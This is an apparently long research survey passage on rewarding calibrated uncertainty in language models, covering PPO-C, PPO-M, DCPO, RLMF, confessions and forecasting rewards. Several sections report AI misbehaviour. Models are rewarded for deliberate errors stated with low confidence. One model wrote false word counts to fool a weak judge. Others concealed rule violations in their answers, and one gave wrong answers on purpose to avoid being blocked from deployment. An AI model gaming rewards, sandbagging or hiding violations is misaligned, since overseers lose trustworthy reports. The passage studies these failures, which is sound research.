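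The table shows how often the optimal policy would hedge three kinds of claim, assuming that the reference model hedges half of each kind, that "probably" counts as 70% confidence and a plain statement as 95%, and that β is 0.1.

| Chance that the claim is true | Hedged, w = 0 | Hedged, w = 1 | Hedged, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 75% | over 99% |
| 80% | 50% | 53% | 65% |
| 90% | 50% | 41% | 13% |

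If the mask hides every hedge, raters' dislike of hedges has no effect. If an imperfect mask lets through a penalty of 0.1 points, the penalty nearly cancels the 0.1125 points that a hedge gains on a 60% claim at w = 1. It exceeds the 0.0125 points that a hedge gains on an 80% claim, so the policy would hedge less than it would with a working mask.

Raising w makes the policy more selective, but it can reward deliberate errors stated with almost no confidence, as the doubled Brier penalty can. If raters score a right answer g points above a wrong one, this can happen once w exceeds g.

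RLCR avoids this problem because a program always gives 1 point for a right answer. When human raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, g is close to 0, and any positive weight favours the deliberate error, which *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls "confidence reward hacking". The calibration score needs an answer key anyway, so developers can use the same key to add a reward for correctness and choose w to match it.

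### Hedges that are accurate but badly written

Neither part of the combined reward depends on how pleasant or useful a hedge is to read. The rater never sees the hedge, and the calibration score depends only on the level of confidence it conveys. "Probably" and a 40-word disclaimer therefore get the same reward if both convey 70% confidence. Only a KL penalty discourages the disclaimer, and many developers train without one.

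A model can also hedge the wrong claim. If the program extracts one level of confidence from the whole answer, a model that is unsure who designed the Tay Bridge can put "probably" next to the date of the collapse and earn the same reward as if it had hedged the designer's name. Scoring each claim separately solves this, but it still gives uncertainty about a drug dose the same weight as uncertainty about a publication date.

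One possible remedy is a second kind of rating, in which raters compare two wordings that express the same confidence in the same claims and choose the more readable one. A general dislike of doubt would then matter less, because both wordings express the same amount of doubt. But raters might still choose the wording that sounds surer to them, so developers would have to check that the two express equal confidence.

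### PPO-C: confidence as a bet on the reward model's score

Leng and colleagues tested a similar design, PPO-C, which needs no answer key. In a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after its response. A program removed the rating and gave the rest of the response to an ordinary reward model, which produced a score r̂. The program then calculated the final reward:

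r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

In this formula, s is the confidence rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w is 2. Δ is a running average of the scores, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's average. A missing rating counts as 0.5, which leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose the running average is 3. The table shows the final reward for an answer that scores 4 and for one that scores 2.

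| Stated confidence | Answer scoring 4 | Answer scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9 | 4 + 2(1)(0.4) = 4.8 | 2 + 2(−1)(0.4) = 1.2 |
| s = 0.1 | 4 + 2(1)(−0.4) = 3.2 | 2 + 2(−1)(−0.4) = 2.8 |

High confidence increases the reward for the better answer and reduces it for the worse one. When w is 2, the formula simplifies to Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ), so confidence works like the size of a bet that the answer will beat the average. A model that states zero confidence earns the average whatever it writes. If w were above 2, a worse answer stated with zero confidence would earn more than a better one.

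The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the model does best by stating either 0% or 100%. If an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1 point above average and a 40% chance of scoring 1 point below, the expected reward is Δ + 0.4s. Stating 60% confidence gains 0.24 points over the average, while stating 100% gains 0.40. If the two chances were reversed, the model would do best by stating 0%. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule, because a model maximises its reward by exaggerating its confidence or its doubt.

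PPO-C also uses the reward model's score as a proxy for correctness. It can therefore reward confidence in a well-written falsehood that scores above average, or doubt about a correct but terse solution to a hard problem that scores below average. Because the average covers all kinds of prompts, whether confidence is rewarded also depends partly on whether that type of question tends to get high scores.

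The threshold has to move with training. When Leng and colleagues fixed Δ at its starting value, calibration was consistently worse. This makes sense because scores tend to rise during training, so most answers then score above the old average and high confidence is nearly always rewarded.

### PPO-M: teaching the reward model which confidence fits

Leng and colleagues' second method, PPO-M, leaves the confidence rating visible and corrects the reward model instead. They had first tested how such ratings affect reward models' scores by adding them to responses from RewardBench, a public collection of preferred and rejected responses. They used a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

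Other reward models had the same bias towards high ratings as the one used to train Llama3-8B. When the researchers put a low rating on the preferred response and a high one on the rejected response, the models chose the rejected response much more often than they had without ratings. Removing the instructions that explained the confidence scale weakened the bias but didn't eliminate it.

To correct this, the researchers made four versions of each pair of responses, with a high and a low rating on both the preferred and the rejected response. They then continued training the reward model to minimise

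L = −log σ( R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low) ) − log σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) )

where σ is the same function that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term teaches the reward model to score the preferred response higher with a high rating. The second teaches it to score the rejected response higher with a low one. The pairs came from 12 public datasets, and where the data allowed, the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality.

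The retrained reward models scored rejected responses higher with low confidence ratings than with high ones, and ranked responses without ratings about as well as before. But a rejected response isn't necessarily false, so PPO-M, like PPO-C, links confidence to raters' preferences rather than to accuracy. The training pairs also compare only high ratings with low ones, so they don't show when 50% or 60% is right.

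### What the two methods changed

The table averages results over six sets of questions for models that answered without reasoning first. The estimate of average confidence is again accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 95% |
| Llama3-8B, PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 92% |
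| Llama3-8B, PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO | 55.7% | 0.40 | 96% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-M | 55.7% | 0.33 | 88% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO-C | 55.1% | 0.35 | 90% |

Both methods improved calibration with little change in accuracy. However, the models mostly became somewhat less confident in all their answers, rather than better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two, averaged between 0.51 and 0.56 in all six cases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B trained with PPO-C was right only 10% of the time when it answered without reasoning, but its confidence was still about 91%.

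Leng and colleagues highlight a result on GSM8K, where Llama3-8B reasoned before answering. With PPO-M, its ECE fell by 6.44 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 2.73. The accuracy gain matches a comparison with the PPO variant in which the original reward model saw the ratings, not with ordinary PPO. Higher accuracy alone would account for 2.73 of the 6.44 points, which leaves a fall of about 4 points in stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, the trained model's most common rating moved from 10 to 9.

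A stronger calibration term made PPO-C better calibrated but slightly worse at general tasks. When w rose from 0.5 to 2, Llama3-8B's average ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.33, but its score fell from 8.03 to 7.87 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and from 14.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests. Ordinary PPO had an ECE of 0.41 and scored 8.00 and 14.6, so the smallest weight had almost no effect on calibration or general performance.

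Combining both methods gave an average ECE of 0.44 without reasoning, worse than ordinary PPO. This is probably because PPO-C removes the rating before scoring, so the retrained reward model can't use what it has learned about ratings.

The same loss worked better when the researchers added it to direct preference optimisation (DPO). With reasoning first, Mistral-7B's average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data produced part of this improvement, with an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.61. The rest came with the confidence terms, which suggests that pairs with high and low ratings can teach a model something about which answers to doubt.

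### DCPO: a separate reward for each part of the text

When every word in a response gets the same combined reward, training can make wrong reasoning more likely just because the model followed it with suitably low confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, proposes DCPO, which applies each reward only to the text it concerns.

The paper's argument for separation applies to a model that is overconfident but tends to be surer of its right answers. Making right answers more likely also raises the model's average confidence, whereas better calibration requires lowering it. In a suitable geometry, the product of the two gradients is

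−ℓ′ · Cov(R, φ)

Here R is whether an answer is right, φ is the confidence attached to it, and ℓ′ is how fast the calibration loss grows with confidence. Under these assumptions, ℓ′ and the covariance are both positive, so the product is negative and the gradients partly oppose each other.

Under DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, and then its confidence from 0 to 1. The reasoning and answer get 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if not. The confidence gets −|q − T| points, where q is the stated confidence and T is a target halfway between the answer's score and the success rate among eight attempts at the same question. If five of the eight are right, the target is about 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. Training compares each reward with the same kind of reward for the other attempts and applies it only to the part of the text that earned it.

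Rewarding the answer and its stated confidence separately removes the reward for deliberate errors. A wrong answer with zero confidence may earn a good confidence reward, but that reward no longer makes the wrong answer more likely. The separation is incomplete because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence.

The paper's theorem assumes a proper scoring rule, but its confidence reward, −|q − T|, isn't one. Suppose a model succeeds on a question 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The model loses 0.20 points on average if it states 0.8, but 0.24 if it states its actual success rate of 0.6. Using squared distance instead would make 0.6 the best choice.

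Even so, the results were good. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B without a KL penalty and tested it on MATH-500 and four sets of competition math problems. All the models in the table output their confidence as a number.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate optimisation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
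| DCPO, target is the outcome only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO, target is the success rate only | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The fourth row is the most direct test of the main idea. Without the separation, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and ECE doubled. The last two rows suggest that the success rate helps accuracy and the outcome helps calibration.

How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on whether the model trained for correctness alone is also asked for its confidence. When it wasn't asked, that model was right 60.4% of the time, 3.9 points above RLCR. When it was, its accuracy fell to 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the correctness-trained model was never trained to give a confidence number.

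The gain in accuracy held for a larger model, Qwen3-14B, with average accuracy of 64.5% for DCPO, 59.8% for RLCR and 64.3% for training on correctness alone. DCPO and RLCR were about equally calibrated, with ECEs of 0.135 and 0.140. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO with Qwen3-8B matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and lowered ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

DCPO depends on the model stating its confidence after the answer, in a separate place, so that a program can easily assign each word to one reward or the other. Ordinary prose isn't laid out this way. In "I'm not sure, but the engineer was probably Thomas Bouch", the doubt comes before the name and can affect which name the model writes. A developer could apply the calibration reward only to "I'm not sure" and "probably", but changing how often the model writes these phrases could still change its claims.

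### Confessions: a report with its own reward

OpenAI has used the same separation to get models to admit misconduct. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule.

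The researchers tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as exploiting a flawed test or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all cases, the proportion of violations it concealed depends on how often it broke instructions. That proportion would be about 9% if it broke them in half of all cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

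Another experiment used the same weak judge to score both answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing a false word count after each sentence. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing chances of success. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating is then more likely to earn the answer a reward. Lying in the confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but an honest admission is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward for the confession.

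They also compared a newer version's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that it had failed an instruction, rather than express uncertainty. The confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model gave wrong answers on purpose because a high score would have prevented its deployment. After training, it often admitted the wrong answers but left out the reason.

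This argument is weaker for factual doubt. A model that wrote false word counts can point to them for the judge to check, but a model that is 70% sure of a date has no such evidence to offer, and a judge without an answer key can't tell whether 70% is right. OpenAI reports that most failed confessions came from genuine confusion, for instance when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Those are the cases in which readers most need a hedge. The tests also measured whether the model admitted breaking instructions, not whether its stated uncertainty was calibrated.

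### Does confidence in a separate field reach the prose?

PPO-C, PPO-M, DCPO and confessions all express the model's uncertainty outside the main answer, in a number or a report. Users mostly read the answer. If training improves only that number or report, a model could write a confident paragraph and then rate its confidence 2 out of 10.

PPO-C hides the numerical rating from the reward model but leaves words such as "probably" visible. If the reward model penalises hedges, PPO-C might encourage the policy to move its doubt out of the prose and into the rating.

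OpenAI found that models sometimes hid bad behaviour in the main answer but admitted it in the confession. The training allows this because the model keeps the reward for a deceptive answer and earns a separate one for admitting the deception. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to detect bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

Some transfer from the number to the prose is still plausible, since the same parameters produce both. A model that learns to estimate its chance of being right could use that estimate when choosing between "was" and "was probably". None of these experiments tested whether models do this.

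*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trained some models to hedge in words and another to predict a numerical confidence, and the two approaches performed about equally well. Neither form seems much harder to learn than the other. But each model learned its own form directly, so the result doesn't show that learning one improves the other.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses a method that could test this. The model reads a short story and answers a question that the story's evidence either settles or leaves open. It can express uncertainty by writing "might" instead of "is", by saying "I don't know", or by giving a low rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers could train a model only on the rating and then check whether it also wrote "might" more often when the evidence left the question open.

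The wording matters because readers judge an answer partly by its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that users who read models' default explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, users estimated its accuracy better and could more reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

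Developers can express a calibrated number in the prose with an editor like the one Yeh and colleagues built, which rewrites hedges to match a target confidence. They can also avoid a separate field for the number by scoring the confidence that readers take from the prose, as Band and colleagues did, while raters judge a copy with the hedges masked. None of the experiments in this section tried this second design, which would need a mask that removes ordinary hedges without changing the claims and a simulated reader that interprets those hedges as people do.

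## What can be rewarded when there is no answer key?

Most calibration rewards tested so far compare stated confidence with a known right answer, which developers often don't have. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests adding a calibration penalty to RLHF, but notes that open-ended text usually has no label to calculate the penalty from.

Developers also depend most on raters for these tasks, because no program can score the answers. These tasks lack an answer key for different reasons. A prediction has a right answer, but nobody knows it yet. A long report may contain hundreds of checkable claims, but few people have time to check them all. Whether advice to change jobs was good depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. On contested questions, informed people disagree, partly about values.

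Researchers have tried, or could try, four substitutes for the truth.

| Substitute | What earns the reward | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own consistency | Confidence that matches how often repeated answers agree | Many samples per question, and a judge to compare them | It rewards confidence in errors the model always makes |
| Delayed truth | A forecast close to what later happens | Waiting, or building questions from old news | Many questions never resolve clearly |
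| Transfer from checkable questions | Accurate confidence where an answer key exists | Expert checking, to find out whether it worked | The skill may not carry over |
| Better-informed raters | Doubt that a rater judges to be warranted | Raters' time, and fact-checks | Raters who can't check a claim fall back on its tone |

### Matching doubt to the model's own consistency

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers should train models for faithful uncertainty. A model would then say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" when it might well contradict itself. Developers can test this by asking the question again, so they don't need to know the correct answer.

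Models are poor at separating their errors from their correct answers. AUROC, which measures this separation, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 in the studies that Yona and colleagues review. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If it hedges those answers instead, readers still get them, with a warning.

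The model has to be rewarded for matching its confidence to its consistency, because rewarding consistency itself can sharply reduce accuracy. Some methods for training without an answer key treat the model's most common answer as the right one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of such training, Qwen2.5-3B worked out the right answers to a chemistry problem and a mechanics problem, then gave "0" as its final answer to both. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received full reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports a run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising.

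### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, reward the match. Metacognition means knowledge of one's own thinking, and the method, RLMF, also rewards the model for judging how well it has expressed its confidence. The first stage works as follows:

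1. The model answers each question 32 times and writes a confidence between 0 and 1 after every sentence.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compares each sentence with other sampled answers. Agreement counts as 1, contradiction as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5. The average, g, is the estimate of internal confidence. If 14 of 20 answers agree that Thomas Bouch designed the Tay Bridge, 4 contradict it and 2 leave it open, g is 0.75.
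3. A program calculates the faithfulness reward, 1 − (c − g)², where c is the stated confidence, and averages it over the sentences.
4. The model rereads its answer and estimates, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The program compares this estimate with the share of sentences in which c was within 0.10 of g. The difference is d.
5. If the answer's faithfulness reward is above the average for the 32 answers, the program multiplies the excess by 2 − d². An accurate self-assessment doubles the excess, and a completely wrong one leaves it unchanged.

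In tests, the researchers sample 20 extra answers to estimate g. During training they reuse the answers that GRPO samples anyway, so the main extra computation is running the judge that compares them. The estimate also stays current because it comes from the model as it is at that moment. A fixed training example of "I don't know" becomes wrong once the model learns the fact, as Yona and colleagues point out.

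RLMF still uses an answer key for part of its reward. The faithfulness reward has a weight of 12, while the rewards for correct answers and for calibration against the truth each have a weight of 1. The total also includes rewards for correct formatting.

The second stage turns the numbers into words. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer as ordinary prose, using a choice of hedges suited to each sentence's score and notes on style or audience. Developers can change the style without repeating the reinforcement learning. In comparisons with an earlier method that trained models on hedged sentence templates, people preferred the rewritten texts for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit in 95–98% of cases.

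Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 questions from PopQA, which asks about people and works that are often obscure. They tested the models on ten datasets, including science, mathematics and unanswerable questions. The table gives averages for the two largest models. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between expressed and internal confidence, weighted so that all levels of internal confidence count equally. The Brier score compares internal confidence with the truth.

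| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the self-assessment steps | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF and rewriting | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the self-assessment steps | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
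| Qwen3-8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMF and rewriting | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 when a prompt asked them to hedge according to their internal confidence.

These scores are less impressive than they look. If a model's internal confidence is spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, it can get a faithfulness of 0.75 by always stating 50%, compared with 0.5 for always stating 100%. RLMF beats 0.75 by less than 0.1. Still, its models were about equally faithful at every level of internal confidence, which a model can't achieve by always stating the same confidence.

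The self-assessment steps made a small difference for Llama and a very large one for Qwen3-8B. The researchers mention that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to close a formatting tag and then wrote gibberish. Part of the gap for Qwen may therefore come from broken output.

The range of test datasets is also weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the researchers trained each model on examples from all ten tasks before reinforcement learning, with the model's estimated internal confidence attached. Without this stage, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness averaged about 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both rewrote the answers and judged how confident they sounded. None of the datasets consisted of advice, forecasts or long reports, for which a reward of this kind would be most useful.

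### Faithful and consistently wrong

Suppose someone asks a model 20 times who designed the Forth Bridge, and it names Thomas Bouch every time. The designers were John Fowler and Benjamin Baker. The model's internal confidence is 1, so the wrong answer "It was certainly Thomas Bouch" is perfectly faithful to that confidence.

| Stated confidence | Faithfulness reward | Brier penalty with an answer key |
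|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The faithfulness reward is highest for the statement that is worst for the reader. Even with RLMF's extra reward for calibration against the truth, the model scores highest by stating about 92% confidence (12/13), because faithfulness has 12 times the weight. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can fix them.

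After RLMF, Llama's stated confidence was much more faithful to its internal confidence, but the internal confidence poorly predicted whether its answers were correct. Its Brier score was 0.26, worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by giving every answer the same confidence of 41%, its average accuracy. Qwen3-8B did better, scoring 0.19 against 0.25 for a constant confidence.

A model can also become more consistent without learning anything. Yona and colleagues note that standard post-training tends to concentrate a model's answers on those it already gave most often. A model that used to name Bouch in 12 of 20 answers may then name him in all 20, and a faithful answer would then drop the hedge.

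The faithfulness reward can also encourage deliberate errors, as can some rewards that use an answer key. If a model invents an engineer whom none of its other answers would name, and states zero confidence, it gets the full faithfulness reward, and it would get the full reward for calibration against the truth too. An honest answer is riskier because the model can misjudge its own consistency. Suppose its answer has a 60% chance of being right, its internal confidence is also 60%, and its stated confidence is off by 0.2. With RLMF's weights, the misstated confidence lowers the reward by 13 × 0.2² = 0.52 points, and trying honestly adds only 0.36, so the invented answer gets a higher reward. Accuracy didn't collapse in the main runs, but when Liu and colleagues removed the reward for right answers in a preliminary test, accuracy on PopQA was 27% instead of 39%. Without an answer key, developers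 would need some other reward to keep the claims good, such as a masked rating.

People may also react badly to hedges that follow a system's own uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people's acceptance of correct contributions fell from 87% to 49% when such hedges wrongly flagged them. Their acceptance of errors that the hedges missed rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Only 13 contributions were wrongly flagged, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

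### Waiting for the truth

A prediction has no answer key when it is made, but it can be scored once the outcome is known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) has a model state the probability of an event and uses the negative Brier score as the reward. Masking hedges would be especially harmful here, because it would remove the probability, which is the content of the forecast.

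The obvious drawback is having to wait for events to settle the questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions as they resolve, and reports better accuracy and Brier scores over eight consecutive days. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found waiting too slow and used old news instead. A model's knowledge stops when its developers finish training it, so news from after that point can still supply questions for it to forecast.

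In their pipeline, one language model used about 248,000 articles to write questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. Another model removed questions that were ambiguous or gave away the answer. About 52,000 of 745,000 candidates remained. Before correction, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, and a model trained on them became worse at forecasting.

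Chandak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to give a short answer and a probability. Rewarding correctness alone produced poor calibration. With RLCR's reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.01 points when the model states that probability honestly, so the model gained little by guessing. They added another point for a right answer, which raises the average to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. On 302 later questions, the final model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model.

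Forecasting rewards are noisy because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. An overconfident forecast that an event will happen scores better than an honest one whenever the event does happen, so a model trained for too long on the same outcomes can drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this drift and suggests stopping training early. A survey by Xu et al., *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adds that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model reasoning that only rationalises what happened.

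Waiting for the outcome also works for only some questions. Chandak and colleagues left out numerical answers, and they left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. For questions about events as late as 2028, they could test only whether the model's forecasts were consistent with one another. Advice is even harder to grade, because if someone changes jobs and is unhappy, we still don't know whether they would have been happier staying.

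### Carrying the skill over from checkable questions

Developers could train calibration on trivia or news and hope that it carries over to advice and reports. Some evidence is encouraging. Both RLCR and the method from Band and colleagues improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, and Chandak and colleagues report that training on news forecasts improved it on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test factual knowledge and reasoning.

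All these tests have answer keys, because researchers couldn't have measured calibration without them. They also mostly ask for short answers with one correct version. A phrase such as "probably" goes with different internal confidence on different question sets, which is a reason for caution about applying these results to even less similar questions, such as those with no answer key.

In a proper test, researchers would train a model only on checkable questions and then try it on work that is expensive but possible to grade. Specialists could review its medical advice, or fact-checkers could check every claim in its research reports. These graders should see the claims with the hedges masked, so that tone doesn't influence the grades. The researchers would then compare the grades with the confidence expressed in the original text. They would also compare the trained model with itself before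 this training and with a model that gives every claim the same confidence.

If claims stated at 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, graders need to check about 100 of them for the 10-point gap to be twice the sampling error. Testing calibration at five confidence levels in three fields would therefore take about 1,500 expert judgements.

The test should also show why the model hedges. Yona and colleagues worry that models may learn shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. A model that did this could look well calibrated on PopQA but fail on advice about a common illness. To check for such shortcuts, researchers could teach the model some obscure facts and leave out others of the same kind. If hedges reflect what the model knows, they should disappear only for the facts it has learned.

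### Raters who see the hedges

The last option is to keep hedges visible and change how raters judge them. OpenAI's over-hedging model of 2022 suggests that telling raters to value humility isn't enough. A better instruction is to judge whether the doubt was warranted. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for a language model acting as rater. The prompt tells the rater to judge whether the answer's confidence fits its correctness, and to treat a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. An answer with mistakes can still score well if it says precisely where it may be wrong, but it scores lower if its doubt is vague.

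This removes the incentive to put a disclaimer on everything. But a rater who follows the prompt has to know which parts are wrong. In the EMBER tests, people given a reference answer judged hedged and plain answers by the same standard, but some language models did not, so a fact-check doesn't guarantee that a model judge will treat both fairly.

Raters also need a way to say that they can't tell. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting them answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty, because a forced choice may not reflect any real preference. It also warns that raters interpret words such as "honest" differently, which is a reason to ask them about specific claims.

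For long reports, developers increasingly replace overall ratings with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents this way and also rewards the quality of the citations behind each claim. Citations make claims easier to check, but a typical rubric does little to encourage models to express doubt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward including something, and only 8.6% to items that penalise faults such as false statements. After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion items, up from 27.6%, while its results on the fault items fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, though the study doesn't show that the weighting caused this.

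A rubric can penalise justified doubt. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence included no trials of whether a treatment prevents infection, so it did not support any figure. A language model treated the lack of trials as zero probability and wrote a rubric that gave full marks for "0.0%". The answer "nobody has tested this" would have scored lower. Fact-checks therefore need a category for questions that the evidence does not answer.

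Contested questions need a different approach, because well-informed raters can still disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains model judges to predict how raters' preferences divide. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, a judge that predicts 70% has an average Brier penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for one that treats the majority view as certain. Developers could use such a judge to find disputed claims and then reward answers that describe the dispute. But a 70% majority doesn't make a claim 70% likely to be true. When experts disagree, an answer should also say so rather than say "I'm not sure", so that the reader knows the question is disputed. Yona and colleagues similarly want models to distinguish a gap in their knowledge from an unclear question or a conflict of values.

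### When hiding hedges still helps

Whether masking is still worthwhile depends on how often raters can tell true claims from false ones and how much they dislike doubt. In a simple model, a rater judges a claim correctly with probability a. They add 1 point for a hedge on a claim they think is false and deduct 1 point for a hedge on a claim they think is true. They also deduct D points for any hedge, because they dislike doubt. If the claim has probability p of being true, a hedge changes the reward on average by

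(2a − 1)(1 − 2p) − D

The table shows which claims a policy would gain by hedging.

| Rater judges claims correctly | Mild dislike of hedges (D = 0.1) | Strong dislike (D = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | None | None |
| 60% | Those less than 25% likely to be true | None |
| 75% | Those less than 40% likely | Those less than 10% likely |
| 90% | Those less than 44% likely | Those less than 25% likely |
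| Always | Those less than 45% likely | Those less than 30% likely |

A rater who is guessing adds only a dislike of hedges to the reward, so every hedge loses reward and masking is clearly better. A rater who is right 90% of the time and only mildly dislikes hedges comes close to the 45% threshold of a perfect rater with the same dislike, so masking hedges from that rater would lose useful information. Knowledge doesn't make up for a strong dislike, because even a perfect rater who had one would discourage hedges on claims with a 40% chance of being true. Raters with a strong dislike need clear instructions as well as fact-checks.

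Developers could use both policies in one answer. A rater would first see the claims and their sources with the hedges masked, and mark each claim true, false or impossible to judge. The hedges would then appear only on the claims marked true or false, and the rater would decide whether the doubt was warranted. In a medical answer, for example, a rater might check a standard dose against a reference book but have no way to judge a prognosis. The model would be rewarded for hedging the dose correctly and would not be penalized for hedging the prognosis. None of the studies described here has tested this arrangement, and its effect on the unchecked claims would again depend on whether the skill transfers.
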